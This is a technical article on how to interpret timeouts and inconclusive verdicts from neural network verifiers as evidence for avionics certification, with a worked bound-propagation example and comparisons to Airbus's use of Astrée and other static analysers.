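# Timeouts and inconclusive verdicts from neural network verifiers as certification evidence

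## What a verifier reports and what certification asks of a tool

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network, which is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output in a permitted set. Aircraft manufacturers are interested in such proofs because aviation authorities want evidence that safety-critical software behaves as intended, and tests can check only some of the inputs. But verifiers often stop without proving or refuting the property, and an applicant for certification then has to decide what, if anything, that result is worth as evidence.

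The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic is a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to do the same job in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

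Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier of the same name. Their property φ7 concerns the network for encounters in which the two aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. With that much time in hand, the network should never advise a strong turn. Written out, the property is

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y,

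where N is the network, X is the input region and Y is the set of outputs in which neither strong turn has the lowest score. X is very large here: distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, every possible angle, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft.

Reluplex searches X for an input whose output falls outside Y. Such an input is a counterexample and shows that the property is violated. If Reluplex proves that no such input exists, the property is verified. On φ7 it did neither before it timed out. A year later, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presented a faster verifier, ReluVal, which finished φ7 in 9,240 seconds, while Reluplex still had no answer after 86,400 seconds (24 hours).

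An instance is a query made of a network, a property and a resource limit. For each instance, the verifier reports a verdict of verified, violated or inconclusive.

### Four kinds of inconclusive verdict

A verifier returns "unknown" when its method finishes without deciding whether the property holds. Many verifiers compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, a technique known as bound propagation, because finding the exact set of outputs requires too much computation. If those limits extend outside the permitted set, the real outputs may or may not do so. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, works this way. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) states that the tool reports a property as verified or falsified only when the result is mathematically certain, and otherwise reports "unknown" because its approximation is not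 tight enough. Running the same method on the same instance for longer does not change the verdict, so the engineer needs a tighter approximation or a smaller input region.

A timeout is different, since the method had not finished when it reached the time limit. The usual cause is branch and bound, in which the verifier splits an undecided instance into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits again where necessary. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the depth of splitting, as *ReluDiff* (2020) points out. So a timeout depends on the machine and the limit, and people often choose the limit for reasons unrelated to the property. For the ACAS Xu benchmark in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances, which adds up to just under the six hours that the rules allotted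 to a benchmark. The original runs on these instances had taken anything from seconds to days.

Running out of memory has much the same cause as a timeout, because the verifier must store its unfinished pieces. Memory failures depend even more on the hardware than timeouts do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that entrants to the 2025 edition of the same competition could choose between machines with 61 and 256 gigabytes of main memory. An instance that exhausts the smaller machine's memory may fit on the larger one.

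The remaining outcomes are tool errors, such as crashes, unsupported layer types and numerical breakdowns. They may provide a good deal of information about the tool but none about the network. Some errors also look like valid verdicts. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a rounding bug in Reluplex led it to return false counterexamples and end early on two ACAS Xu networks that satisfied the property under test. A crash would have been preferable because it would not have been mistaken for a verdict of "violated".

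Published results often merge these kinds. The 2025 competition awards zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown" alike, which is sensible for ranking tools but less helpful to an engineer deciding what to do next. *ReluDiff*, which presents a verifier for comparing two versions of a network, reports 54 problems that the new tool verified and on which ReluVal had timed out, and another 115 on which an older tool, DeepPoly, had been too inaccurate to reach a proof. The results tables count both groups as undetermined, although a faster computer might have let ReluVal finish some of the 54 and would not have helped DeepPoly with the 115.

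### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never reports "verified" for a property that is false. A complete verifier would decide every instance it supports if it had unlimited time and memory. Neither quality implies the other. For example, a verifier that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless.

The word "sound" has a second meaning in this literature. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) describes a tool that searches only for counterexamples. It samples inputs, keeps the ones that push the output towards a violation, and narrows the search around them. The paper calls the tool sound but not complete, meaning that every counterexample it returns is real, but finding none does not prove that none exist. Soundness in this sense covers only the "violated" verdict. For certification, the soundness of "verified"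 matters most because that verdict is harder to check. Anyone can test a counterexample by running it through the network once, but there is no such quick check for a claim about every point in a region. When tools disagree in the 2025 competition, the one that claims a violation must therefore produce an input, which the organisers run through the network themselves.

A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound in exact arithmetic but implemented it in floating point, because exact arithmetic was too slow. They measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it grew too large. They state that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT has a mode that always rounds in the pessimistic direction, so that the computed range contains the true value. This mode runs only on a CPU,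 not a GPU, and the user can switch it off to save time. Whether a "verified" result from PyRAT is sound with respect to real arithmetic therefore depends on this setting, so readers of the results need to know which setting the engineer used.

Completeness also has conditions. One is that it covers only the instances a verifier supports. Das and Mohalik mention that the verifier VeriNet is complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For networks with smoother units, it is only sound.

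The condition about unlimited time is the more serious limitation. Each ReLU has two states, so a network with n of them splits into at most 2ⁿ cases, and within each case the network is a linear function that standard methods can check. A verifier that works through all the cases must finish eventually. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good verifiers avoid nearly all of this work. Reluplex, for example, needed about 1.5 million splits in total to prove its property φ1 on 41 networks. But Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

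A complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Every supported instance needs some finite running time T, which nobody knows in advance. With a limit of t seconds, the tool decides the instance if T is at most t and otherwise reports a timeout. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a description of PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but every project has limited time. ReluVal decided φ7 in 9,240 seconds, so on the same machine it would have timed out under the competition's 116-second limit. In practice, the only remaining advantage of completeness is that a larger time budget may help, whereas it will not help an incomplete method that has already finished.

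### What an inconclusive verdict says about the property

A timeout does not logically imply that a property holds or that it fails, and Reluplex timed out in both cases. Besides φ7, it timed out on φ1 for four of the 45 networks. φ1 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold. Later tools settled both questions. In Das and Mohalik's evaluation, φ7 is false for the network in question, and φ1 is true for all 45.

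A timeout might be weak evidence that a property holds, but it is not a proof. A counterexample can turn up early in a search, whereas a proof has to cover every case, so a long search without a result might suggest that no counterexample exists. Reluplex's timings lend this some support. It spent about 2,350 seconds on average on each of the 35 networks that violate φ2, and about 9,600 on each of the 41 for which it proved φ1, although the two properties cover the same input region. But it took more than 40,000 seconds to find the one counterexample to φ8, and it never found one to φ7. Any such tendency is specific to the tool and the set of problems, so an applicant who wanted to rely on it would have to establish it separately as a statistical claim.

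### The certification documents

If a manufacturer submitted the φ1 results, 41 proofs and four timeouts, to an aviation authority, documents from 2011 would govern the submission. They predate Reluplex by about five years, so how they apply to a neural network verifier is largely open to argument.

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. The American body RTCA publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. It lists objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence that shows they are satisfied. An objective is a result that the development process has to achieve, such as source code that conforms to the project's coding standards. Software is assigned a level from A, the most demanding, to D, according to how severe the consequences of a failure would be, and the level determines which objectives apply. The standard gets its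 official standing in Europe from *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one means, though not the only one, of showing compliance. An applicant who takes this route should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level.

That last requirement affects incomplete proofs. Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence wholly or partly satisfies an objective. If every objective has to be met, partial credit alone cannot satisfy one, and the applicant must bring other evidence for the remainder. This follows from the rule, but EASA's document does not discuss results that a tool leaves undecided.

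DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, for applicants who offer mathematical proof as part of their evidence. It adds some objectives, modifies others, and sets conditions that a formal analysis has to meet. EASA advises applicants not to use a supplement as a stand-alone document. A proof about a network therefore has to serve an objective within the wider DO-178C process.

DO-330 covers the qualification of software tools. O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* quotes a definition of a software tool that includes programs that help to develop, transform, test or analyse other software, so it covers a verifier. DO-330 has its own objectives and is not a supplement, so industries other than aviation can also use it. It defines five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Under DO-178C, the level depends on what an error in the tool could do and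 how heavily the applicant relies on its output. A verifier cannot insert an error into the aircraft's software, but it can fail to detect one. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that TQL-5 is enough if the applicant claims credit only for objectives about the item the tool examined. If the applicant also uses the proofs to justify dropping or reducing other verification, software at levels A and B requires TQL-4.

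If such a tool's output replaces a review or a test and nobody verifies that output, an error in the tool enters the evidence undetected. Qualification addresses this risk by giving the authority grounds to believe that the tool is at least as dependable as the work it replaces.

The tool operational requirements (TOR) are the DO-330 document that states what a tool must do in its user's environment for its output to be relied on. The tool's user normally writes them, and they need to cover only the functions that this user depends on. The developer then refines them into more detailed requirements. The user must also validate the TOR, which Pothon describes as checking that the requirements are complete and relevant for the certification credit claimed. FAS's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), an informational paper, clarifies this step. An applicant who claims more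 credit from a verifier's proofs must therefore require more of the tool, including how it behaves when it produces no proof.

None of these documents was written for trained networks, and the guidance that does address them is still provisional. The second issue of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* offers a first set of usable objectives and is explicitly not definitive guidance. It refers to industry standards that were still being prepared when it was published.

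Qualification mainly guards against a false "verified" verdict. An inconclusive verdict is a different hazard. The tool has made no mistake, but its output can be misread later, for instance by a script that counts every instance without a counterexample as a pass. So an applicant's first question is what the TOR must require of the verifier, and of the people and scripts that read its output, when a verdict is inconclusive.

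The other question is how the undecided fraction affects the credit. This fraction is the share of instances with an inconclusive verdict, or the share of the input region if the applicant states how to weight it. For φ1 under Reluplex, it was four networks out of 45, or about 9 per cent. But each ACAS Xu network handles one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so the four timeouts leave the property unproved throughout four operating conditions. The 9 per cent figure does not account for how often an aircraft meets those conditions, which may be rarely or on every flight.

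## Why bound propagation ends in "unknown": a worked example

A network with two neurons is enough to show why a verifier can fail to prove a true property. The network has one input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

As before, a ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The property is that f(x) ≤ 0.1 for every x in the range.

The property is true. Below x = −0.5 both neurons output 0, so f is 0. Between −0.5 and 0 only the second neuron is on, and f falls from 0 to −0.5. Above 0 both are on, and f = x − (x + 0.5) = −0.5. The maximum is 0, which is 0.1 below the threshold. A network of useful size has far too many linear pieces to check one by one like this. A verifier that uses bound propagation instead computes an upper bound on f and compares it with 0.1.

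### Interval arithmetic

The method that requires the least computation passes a range of values through the network. The first neuron, ReLU(x), outputs between 0 and 1. For the second, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron outputs between 0 and 1.5. Within these ranges, the difference is largest when the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. Since 1 is more than 0.1, the verdict is "unknown".

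No input produces that combination. The first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most −0.5. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on the same x. In the simplest example, from Lemesle and colleagues, x is between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. Every layer of a network combines the same inputs again, so this loss of information recurs at each one.

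### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines, which preserve the dependence on x. Let z be the number that enters a neuron, and let l and u be lower and upper limits on z. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u is at most 0, it is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it may be on or off, and the verifier uses the linear relaxation

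αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the input that is never smaller than f. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) call this method CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

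In the example, the first neuron enters f with a plus sign, so the verifier needs its upper line. With l = −1 and u = 1, that line is 0.5(x + 1). The second neuron enters with a minus sign, so the verifier needs its lower line. Here l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the rule picks slope 1, and the line is x + 0.5. Together they give

f(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − (x + 0.5) = −0.5x,

which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5. That is half the interval bound and still too large.

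The rule treats each neuron on its own and takes no account of how the output uses it. Leaving α free gives

f(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − α(x + 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 − 0.5α.

Over the range from −1 to 1, the maximum of the right-hand side is |0.5 − α| + 0.5 − 0.5α. This is smallest at α = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for good slopes in small gradient steps, a technique now known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the search stops early, though it may be looser.

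The area rule can only set α to 0 or 1, so it never picks 0.5. On this network it gives a worse bound than the older method Fast-Lin, which sets α to u/(u − l), or 0.75 here, and gets a bound of 0.375. On two large networks, Zhang and colleagues found that their rule certified input changes 19 to 26 per cent larger on average than Fast-Lin did. The newer rule is therefore the better default, but it can still do worse on a particular instance.

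### The triangle relaxation

It is natural to ask whether some other line would do better than 0.25. None does, as long as the verifier treats the neurons one at a time. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with three sides:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Maximising f under these constraints is a linear program, which standard solvers solve exactly. The maximum is again 0.25, reached at x = −0.5 with the first neuron's output at 0.25 and the second's at 0. In the real network the first neuron outputs 0 at x = −0.5, so this point lies in the triangle but not on the ReLU's graph, and is a counterexample only to the relaxation.

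The linear program and α-CROWN agree here because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the best slopes reach the linear program's optimum whenever both methods start from the same limits l and u. In deeper networks, optimizing the slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program, because better slopes in early layers also tighten l and u in later ones, while the linear program has to hold them fixed. This example offers no such gain, since both neurons take their input directly from x and their limits are already exact.

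All three methods therefore end in "unknown" on a true property. Now suppose that the threshold were 0.3 instead of 0.1. The network, the input range and the true maximum are all unchanged, but the verdict depends on which method the engineer configured:

| Method | Upper bound on f | f ≤ 0.1 | f ≤ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| CROWN, usual slope rule | 0.5 | unknown | unknown |
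| α-CROWN or triangle linear program | 0.25 | unknown | verified |
| Split at x = 0, then α-CROWN | 0 | verified | verified |

An "unknown" verdict therefore depends on both the property and the verifier's configuration, which is a reason for the TOR to fix the configuration. The verdict also omits the bound that the verifier did prove. α-CROWN fails to prove f ≤ 0.1 but does prove f ≤ 0.25, and an engineer who sees only "unknown" cannot tell whether the proved bound was 0.25, 1 or 1,000.

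### Splitting the problem

The last row of the table uses branch and bound. The verifier splits the range at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on, and bounds each half separately.

In the right half, both neurons are always on, so nothing needs approximating and the bound is exactly −0.5. In the left half, the first neuron is off and the second is still unstable, with limits −0.5 and 0.5. The bound there is the maximum of −α(x + 0.5) over that half, which is 0 when α = 0. Both bounds are below 0.1, so the verifier proves the property with a single split.

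Even here, the result depends on the verifier's configuration. In the left half, u equals |l|, so CROWN's usual rule picks slope 1 and gives a bound of 0.5. That half stays undecided until the verifier splits it again at −0.5. Interval arithmetic decides the left half, with a bound of 0, but not the right, where its bound is 0.5. A tool that ran both fast methods and kept the smaller bound in each half would finish after one split.

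With a single input, splitting the range and splitting a neuron are equivalent. With thousands of inputs, as in image networks, splitting input ranges is impractical, so most verifiers split neurons, with one subproblem assuming z ≥ 0 and the other z < 0. Plain bound propagation makes poor use of these assumptions. Suppose a tool splits both neurons of the example but still computes bounds over the whole range from −1 to 1. One of the four combinations has the first neuron on and the second off, which is impossible because it requires both x ≥ 0 and x < −0.5. If the tool ignores this conflict, it finds f = x and a bound of 1, and it has no neurons left to split.

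Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete for this reason when it relies on such bounds alone. They therefore call a linear programming solver, which detects impossible combinations, whenever bound propagation gets stuck. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the slow solver by adding each split constraint to the bound with a weight β of at least 0. In the impossible case above, x + 0.5 is negative, so x ≤ x − β(x + 0.5). Setting β = 1 makes the right-hand side −0.5, which removes the false alarm. An applicant therefore cannot establish that a tool is complete just by stating that it uses branch and bound. Without some treatment of split constraints, the tool can still return "unknown" no matter how long it runs.

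Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a larger network, trained to resist attacks, using 200 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The property to verify was that small changes to the pixels do not change the network's answer. A search for counterexamples showed that no method could verify more than 76.5 per cent of the images. A single pass of bound propagation verified 1.0 per cent in a tenth of a second per image. A much slower relaxation verified 43.4 per cent and took over 20 hours per image. Their own method, which uses branch and bound, verified 70.5 per cent in about 21 seconds per image. The first method therefore left 75.5 per cent of the images undecided, and the last left 6 per cent.

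### How "unknown" becomes "timeout"

A verifier that can split unstable neurons into on and off cases rarely has to stop at "unknown", because there is usually another neuron to split. Stable neurons need no splitting, so k unstable neurons produce at most 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. The verifier could settle each combination exactly, but it may run out of time before reaching them all.

A verifier that bounds a million subproblems a second would need about 18 minutes in the worst case for k = 30, which gives 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. It would need nearly 36 years for k = 50, which gives about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. Within the 116-second limit from the 2023 competition, it could finish the worst case for 26 unstable neurons but not for 27. A computer a thousand times faster would raise that number by only ten.

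A million subproblems a second is also optimistic. On one benchmark network, Wang and colleagues' verifier averaged about 208,000 subproblems in 118 seconds on a GPU, or roughly 1,760 a second. At that rate, the worst case for 30 neurons would take about a week.

Giving a verifier more memory may only turn out-of-memory failures into timeouts. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran complete verifiers on 79 image networks with a limit of one hour per instance. With 3 gigabytes of memory, the verifier nnenum ran out on 746 of 2,500 MNIST instances. With 30 gigabytes it never ran out, but more than 640 timeouts replaced those failures.

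Wang and colleagues point out that a verifier that stops early still has a valid bound for the whole region, which is the worst of the bounds on the remaining pieces. A report of "timeout, f ≤ 0.12 proved" would give an engineer a much better idea of what to do next than "timeout" alone.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed input is quick, but a method that decided every case in time polynomial in the size of the network would make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time too, including many that have resisted decades of work. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

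The result concerns the hardest instances as networks grow. It doesn't imply that a typical instance is hard, or that an instance was hard because a tool timed out on it. A network like the example, with one input and a single hidden layer but 50 neurons, would have 2⁵⁰ on/off combinations if its neurons could switch independently. But each neuron switches at only one value of x, so the range breaks into at most 51 pieces, and a verifier could check them all with very little computation. The two-neuron network has three pieces for the same reason, and one split was enough because fixing the first neuron in the "on" state also fixed the second.

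Measured running times are consistent with this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested three networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, on 100 properties each. Their verifier decided over 90 per cent of the properties within 10 seconds. After an hour, 3, 2 and 0 per cent were still undecided on the three networks. Multiplying the time by 360 settled less than a tenth of the properties, so doubling the limit will probably resolve few of the remaining timeouts.

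Those timeouts depend on the verifier as well as the problem. On the first of the three networks, an older verifier that bounds subproblems by linear programming timed out on 36 per cent of the properties. Wang and colleagues' verifier timed out on 6 per cent with the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, and on 3 per cent with a better rule. The older figure comes from different hardware, and part of the new method's advantage is that it can use a GPU. Either way, about nine in ten of the older verifier's timeouts were due to the state of the tools rather than the limits of computation.

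### Which instances stay undecided

A method that does not split verifies a true property exactly when its error is no larger than the margin. The error is the distance between the computed bound and the true maximum, and the margin is the distance between the true maximum and the threshold. In the example, α-CROWN has an error of 0.25, so it fails with a margin of 0.1 and succeeds with a margin of 0.3. Splitting reduces the error, and a smaller margin generally requires more splits, so properties that are true by a small margin are the most likely to run out of time.

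Wide input regions increase the error in two ways. At z = 0, the upper line of the relaxation is |l|u/(u − l) above the ReLU. For limits of −w and w, this gap is w/2, so doubling the range doubles the gap. A wider region also contains the switching points of more neurons. In the example, no neurons are unstable for inputs from 0 to 1, so CROWN's bound is exact, but two are unstable for inputs from −1 to 1.

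König ran two verifiers on the same 2,500 MNIST instances with two sizes of region. When each pixel could change by 0.012 of its full range, 1,447 of the 5,000 runs ended undecided. That rose to 2,971 when each pixel could change by 0.2. Widening a region does not always leave more runs undecided, because it can also make the property false, and a blatant violation is easy to find. On König's CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, three GPU verifiers together decided 2,364 of 2,500 instances at the smaller size, and 2,262 of those were violations. The difficult regions are wide enough to loosen the bounds but too narrow to contain an obvious counterexample.

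The error grows with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before it. Suppose the output of the example, f, feeds a third ReLU. The true range of f is −0.5 to 0, so this neuron never switches on. But even with the best slopes, the computed range is −0.75 to 0.25. The verifier therefore has to treat the neuron as unstable, which adds another approximation and another candidate for splitting.

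Wang and colleagues' results on fully connected MNIST networks are consistent with this. With 100 neurons per layer, the undecided fraction was 14.3 per cent for the 5 × 100 network and 20.0 per cent for the deeper 8 × 100 network. With 200 neurons per layer, the fractions were 12.7 per cent for the shallower network and 17.6 per cent for the deeper one. But depth is not the only factor. Of the three CIFAR-10 networks described above, only the one called "Deep" had no timeouts. Its properties had their own region sizes, which can easily outweigh the effect of a few extra layers.

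Some instances are undecided for reasons unrelated to bounds. König ran five CPU verifiers on the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, and each returned an error on at least 1,400 of 2,500 instances, mostly because it could not process the network's structure. An engineer who blamed loose bounds for these errors would waste time adjusting slopes and splitting rules.

### Training a network to be verifiable

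The other way to reduce the undecided fraction is to change the network. Training for verifiability involves computing the verifier's bounds and penalising the network when they are loose, so that it learns weights that give tight bounds. Bound propagation suits this use because it is fast.

Adding 1 to the input of each neuron in the example gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1.5). Neither neuron now switches off between −1 and 1, so CROWN has nothing to approximate and its bound is exactly −0.5. But the output is also −0.5 throughout that range, so the function has lost its original bend. A network with few unstable neurons in a region is close to linear there, which may or may not be acceptable for the task.

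Training against attacks, by contrast, makes counterexamples rarer without necessarily making it easier to prove that none exist. On one CIFAR-10 network trained this way, Wang and colleagues found no counterexamples for 65.0 per cent of the images, but their verifier could prove the property for only 46.5 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that bound propagation verifies more on networks trained with bounds. König's 2025 inventory of benchmark networks lists the large convolutional MNIST network from the ERAN toolkit as trained with DiffAI, which uses bounds during training. Wang and colleagues verified 71.1 per cent of images on the large network with a single pass of bound propagation, out of a possible 80.4 per cent. On ERAN's small MNIST network, a single pass verified 15.8 per cent out of a possible 73.2, and branch and bound raised this to 72.7. The comparison is only suggestive, because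 the networks differ in size and König lists three versions of the small one with different training.

A poor network can also have a small undecided fraction. Wang and colleagues left no images undecided on one CIFAR-10 network, but verified only 24.8 per cent of them. For the rest, the network's answer was wrong from the start or became wrong after a small change to the pixels. An applicant who wants the benefit of verifiable training has to decide on it early, because retraining changes the weights, and every proof about the old network then has to be run again.

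## Unproved results from conventional static analysers and provers

Aircraft manufacturers were already proving properties of ordinary software in the early 2000s, and their tools also left some results undecided. This is unavoidable for a sound tool, because no algorithm can decide every property of every program. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, raises an alarm wherever it cannot rule out an error. The alarm is false if no real execution causes the error, and true otherwise.

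An alarm is less informative than a neural network verifier's verdict because it can mean either "violated" or "unknown" and comes without a counterexample. An engineer usually has to read the code to find out whether the error is real.

### What DO-333 requires

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, covers three kinds of formal analysis: deductive proof, model checking, and abstract interpretation, which computes a safe approximation of everything a program can do. Bound propagation is a form of abstract interpretation, so the supplement could plausibly cover a neural network verifier.

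Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain what the DO-333 supplement requires. The tool must be sound, and engineers must understand and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of values that a sensor can deliver. Measuring how much of the code was exercised makes sense for tests but not for a proof, so DO-333 replaces that measurement with four checks: that every requirement has sufficient evidence, that the set of requirements is complete, that data flows only where the design intended, and that all code has a requirement behind it. The supplement also expects someone to review the results of the analysis and explain any discrepancies, as DO-178C does for tests.

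None of the four activities, as Moy and Ledinot describe them, deals specifically with an analysis that stops without an answer, but some consequences can be inferred. A requirement that the tool failed to prove lacks the evidence sought in the first activity, so the applicant has to find that evidence elsewhere. If a proof was expected and the tool did not produce it, that is also a discrepancy that someone has to explain. But a few failures need not disqualify the rest of the analysis. DO-333 lets applicants use formal methods "in a very selective manner to partially address a small set of objectives", in which case tests or reviews must supply the remaining evidence.

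*Formal Methods Case Studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014), published by NASA, applies all three kinds of analysis to a flight guidance system. The case studies illustrate the evidence an applicant could offer, but they are not a complete certification effort. Practice at Airbus gives a better idea of how engineers deal with unresolved results.

### How Airbus reduced Astrée's alarms

Astrée is an abstract interpretation tool that tries to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, numbers too large for their format, or accesses outside an array. *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (Delmas and Souyris, 2007) describes how Airbus ran it on a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

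The engineers required every false alarm to disappear in a more precise run. Failing that, the user had to prove that the error was impossible in the program's real environment. They did not allow even a few leftover alarms, partly because an alarm affects the analysis of the code that follows it. Another paper by the same two engineers, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007), gives an example. Suppose that x is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the program computes 1/x twice. Astrée raises an alarm only for the first division, because it assumes that the program stops there if x is 0 and therefore takes x to be between 1 and 10 at the second. An alarm that nobody investigates can hide others in this way, so there may be fewer alarms than possible errors.

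To investigate an alarm, the engineers traced the ranges Astrée had computed backwards through the program until they found a sudden jump. Some alarms led to a reusable block of code called SYNC. One copy had an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, for which Astrée computed an output between −1 million and 1.4 million. That value reached a second copy, where the computed range grew to the largest the number format allows. The ranges grew this much because of how Astrée handles the program's main loop, which can run up to 3.6 million times. Astrée enlarges its ranges in jumps until they stop growing, rather than following every pass, and here it made these jumps too often. No existing setting controlled this, so the tool's developers added one. With the new setting, 327 alarms remained.

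Many of those alarms came from a function that interpolates between the entries of a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the example the engineers studied, the entries rise by more than 1 at each step, so the divisor is always more than 1. Astrée nevertheless computed a range of 0 to 45 for it, because it did not track that one entry always directly follows the other, just as interval arithmetic does not track that both terms of x − x are the same. The engineers set Astrée to analyse each position in the table separately, which is the same technique as splitting an input region. This removed all the alarms inside the function and many others that depended on its output, leaving 11.

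Some of the last 11 alarms were true. In one case, the program checks that two inputs are each at least 25 and then divides by their sum. Both inputs can change between the check and the division, so the sum could still be 0. The second paper describes a constant too large for the variable that stores it. The C standard leaves the result to the compiler, and the engineers suggest writing the constant differently.

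Delmas and Souyris report the final count as zero alarms, but the other paper, Souyris and Delmas, reports it as zero false alarms. A certification record needs to state which count it gives, because a program with an unfixed real error can still have zero false alarms.

The engineers preferred a more precise run to a written explanation because investigating alarms by hand is slow and error-prone. Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's creators, calls manual inspection of the code "extremely costly". But engineers can't always get the precision they need by themselves. On another Airbus program, which reformats messages, splitting the analysis did not remove the alarm they were studying, and Astrée's developers had to improve the tool again. Delmas and Souyris also warn that any change to a program can make the analysis too imprecise again.

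Astrée did well on other flight control software. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* states that the tool first reached zero false alarms on the Airbus A340's primary flight control software. According to IEEE CSS (2019), it analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours with no false alarms. Its developers had specialised it for this family of programs, for example by adding a method for the digital filters that control software uses. An engineer could therefore not expect the same results on other kinds of software.

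These results also do not establish what an authority accepted. In 2009, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, still listed Astrée's proofs among the techniques Airbus was validating for future use. Airbus had by then qualified Caveat, a program prover, as well as aiT, which computes an upper limit on a program's running time, and Stackanalyzer, which computes one on its use of stack memory.

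The last two tools avoid false alarms by reporting a number. If aiT's approximation is too coarse, its limit is higher than necessary, and the engineer can compare that limit with the time available. The bound that a neural network verifier has proved when it stops could be used in the same way.

### Justifying checks one by one

Some tools let engineers close an undecided result with a written reason. Polyspace, a commercial static analyser, colours each operation it checks green if it proves the operation safe, red if it finds a definite error, grey if the operation is unreachable, and orange if it cannot decide. Engineers review the orange checks and can mark any of them as justified, with a comment.

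SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof, offers something similar. An engineer who concludes that an unproved check is a false alarm can annotate the code with the reason. The proof tool's summary then counts the check as justified, in a separate column from the checks it proved.

Neither tool verifies the reason a person gives for marking a check as justified. A justified check is therefore a human review of one operation and should arguably be credited as one. Keeping these checks in their own category lets an authority see how much of the evidence depends on human judgement. Counting them as either "passed" or "failed" would be misleading.

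A justification can also become outdated when the code or its environment changes. An engineer might close a division-by-zero check because a sensor never delivers a value below 5, but a later version of the aircraft might use a different sensor. The tool would still count the check as justified, so someone has to review the reasons again after each change.

### Program proof in place of unit tests

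Airbus has also used proofs to replace some of its unit tests, which run one function at a time on chosen inputs. For a unit proof, an engineer writes the function's requirements as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs. After the C code is written, a proof tool tries to show that the code meets those conditions for every permitted input. Airbus has used the tool Caveat for unit proof since 2002, and Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M.

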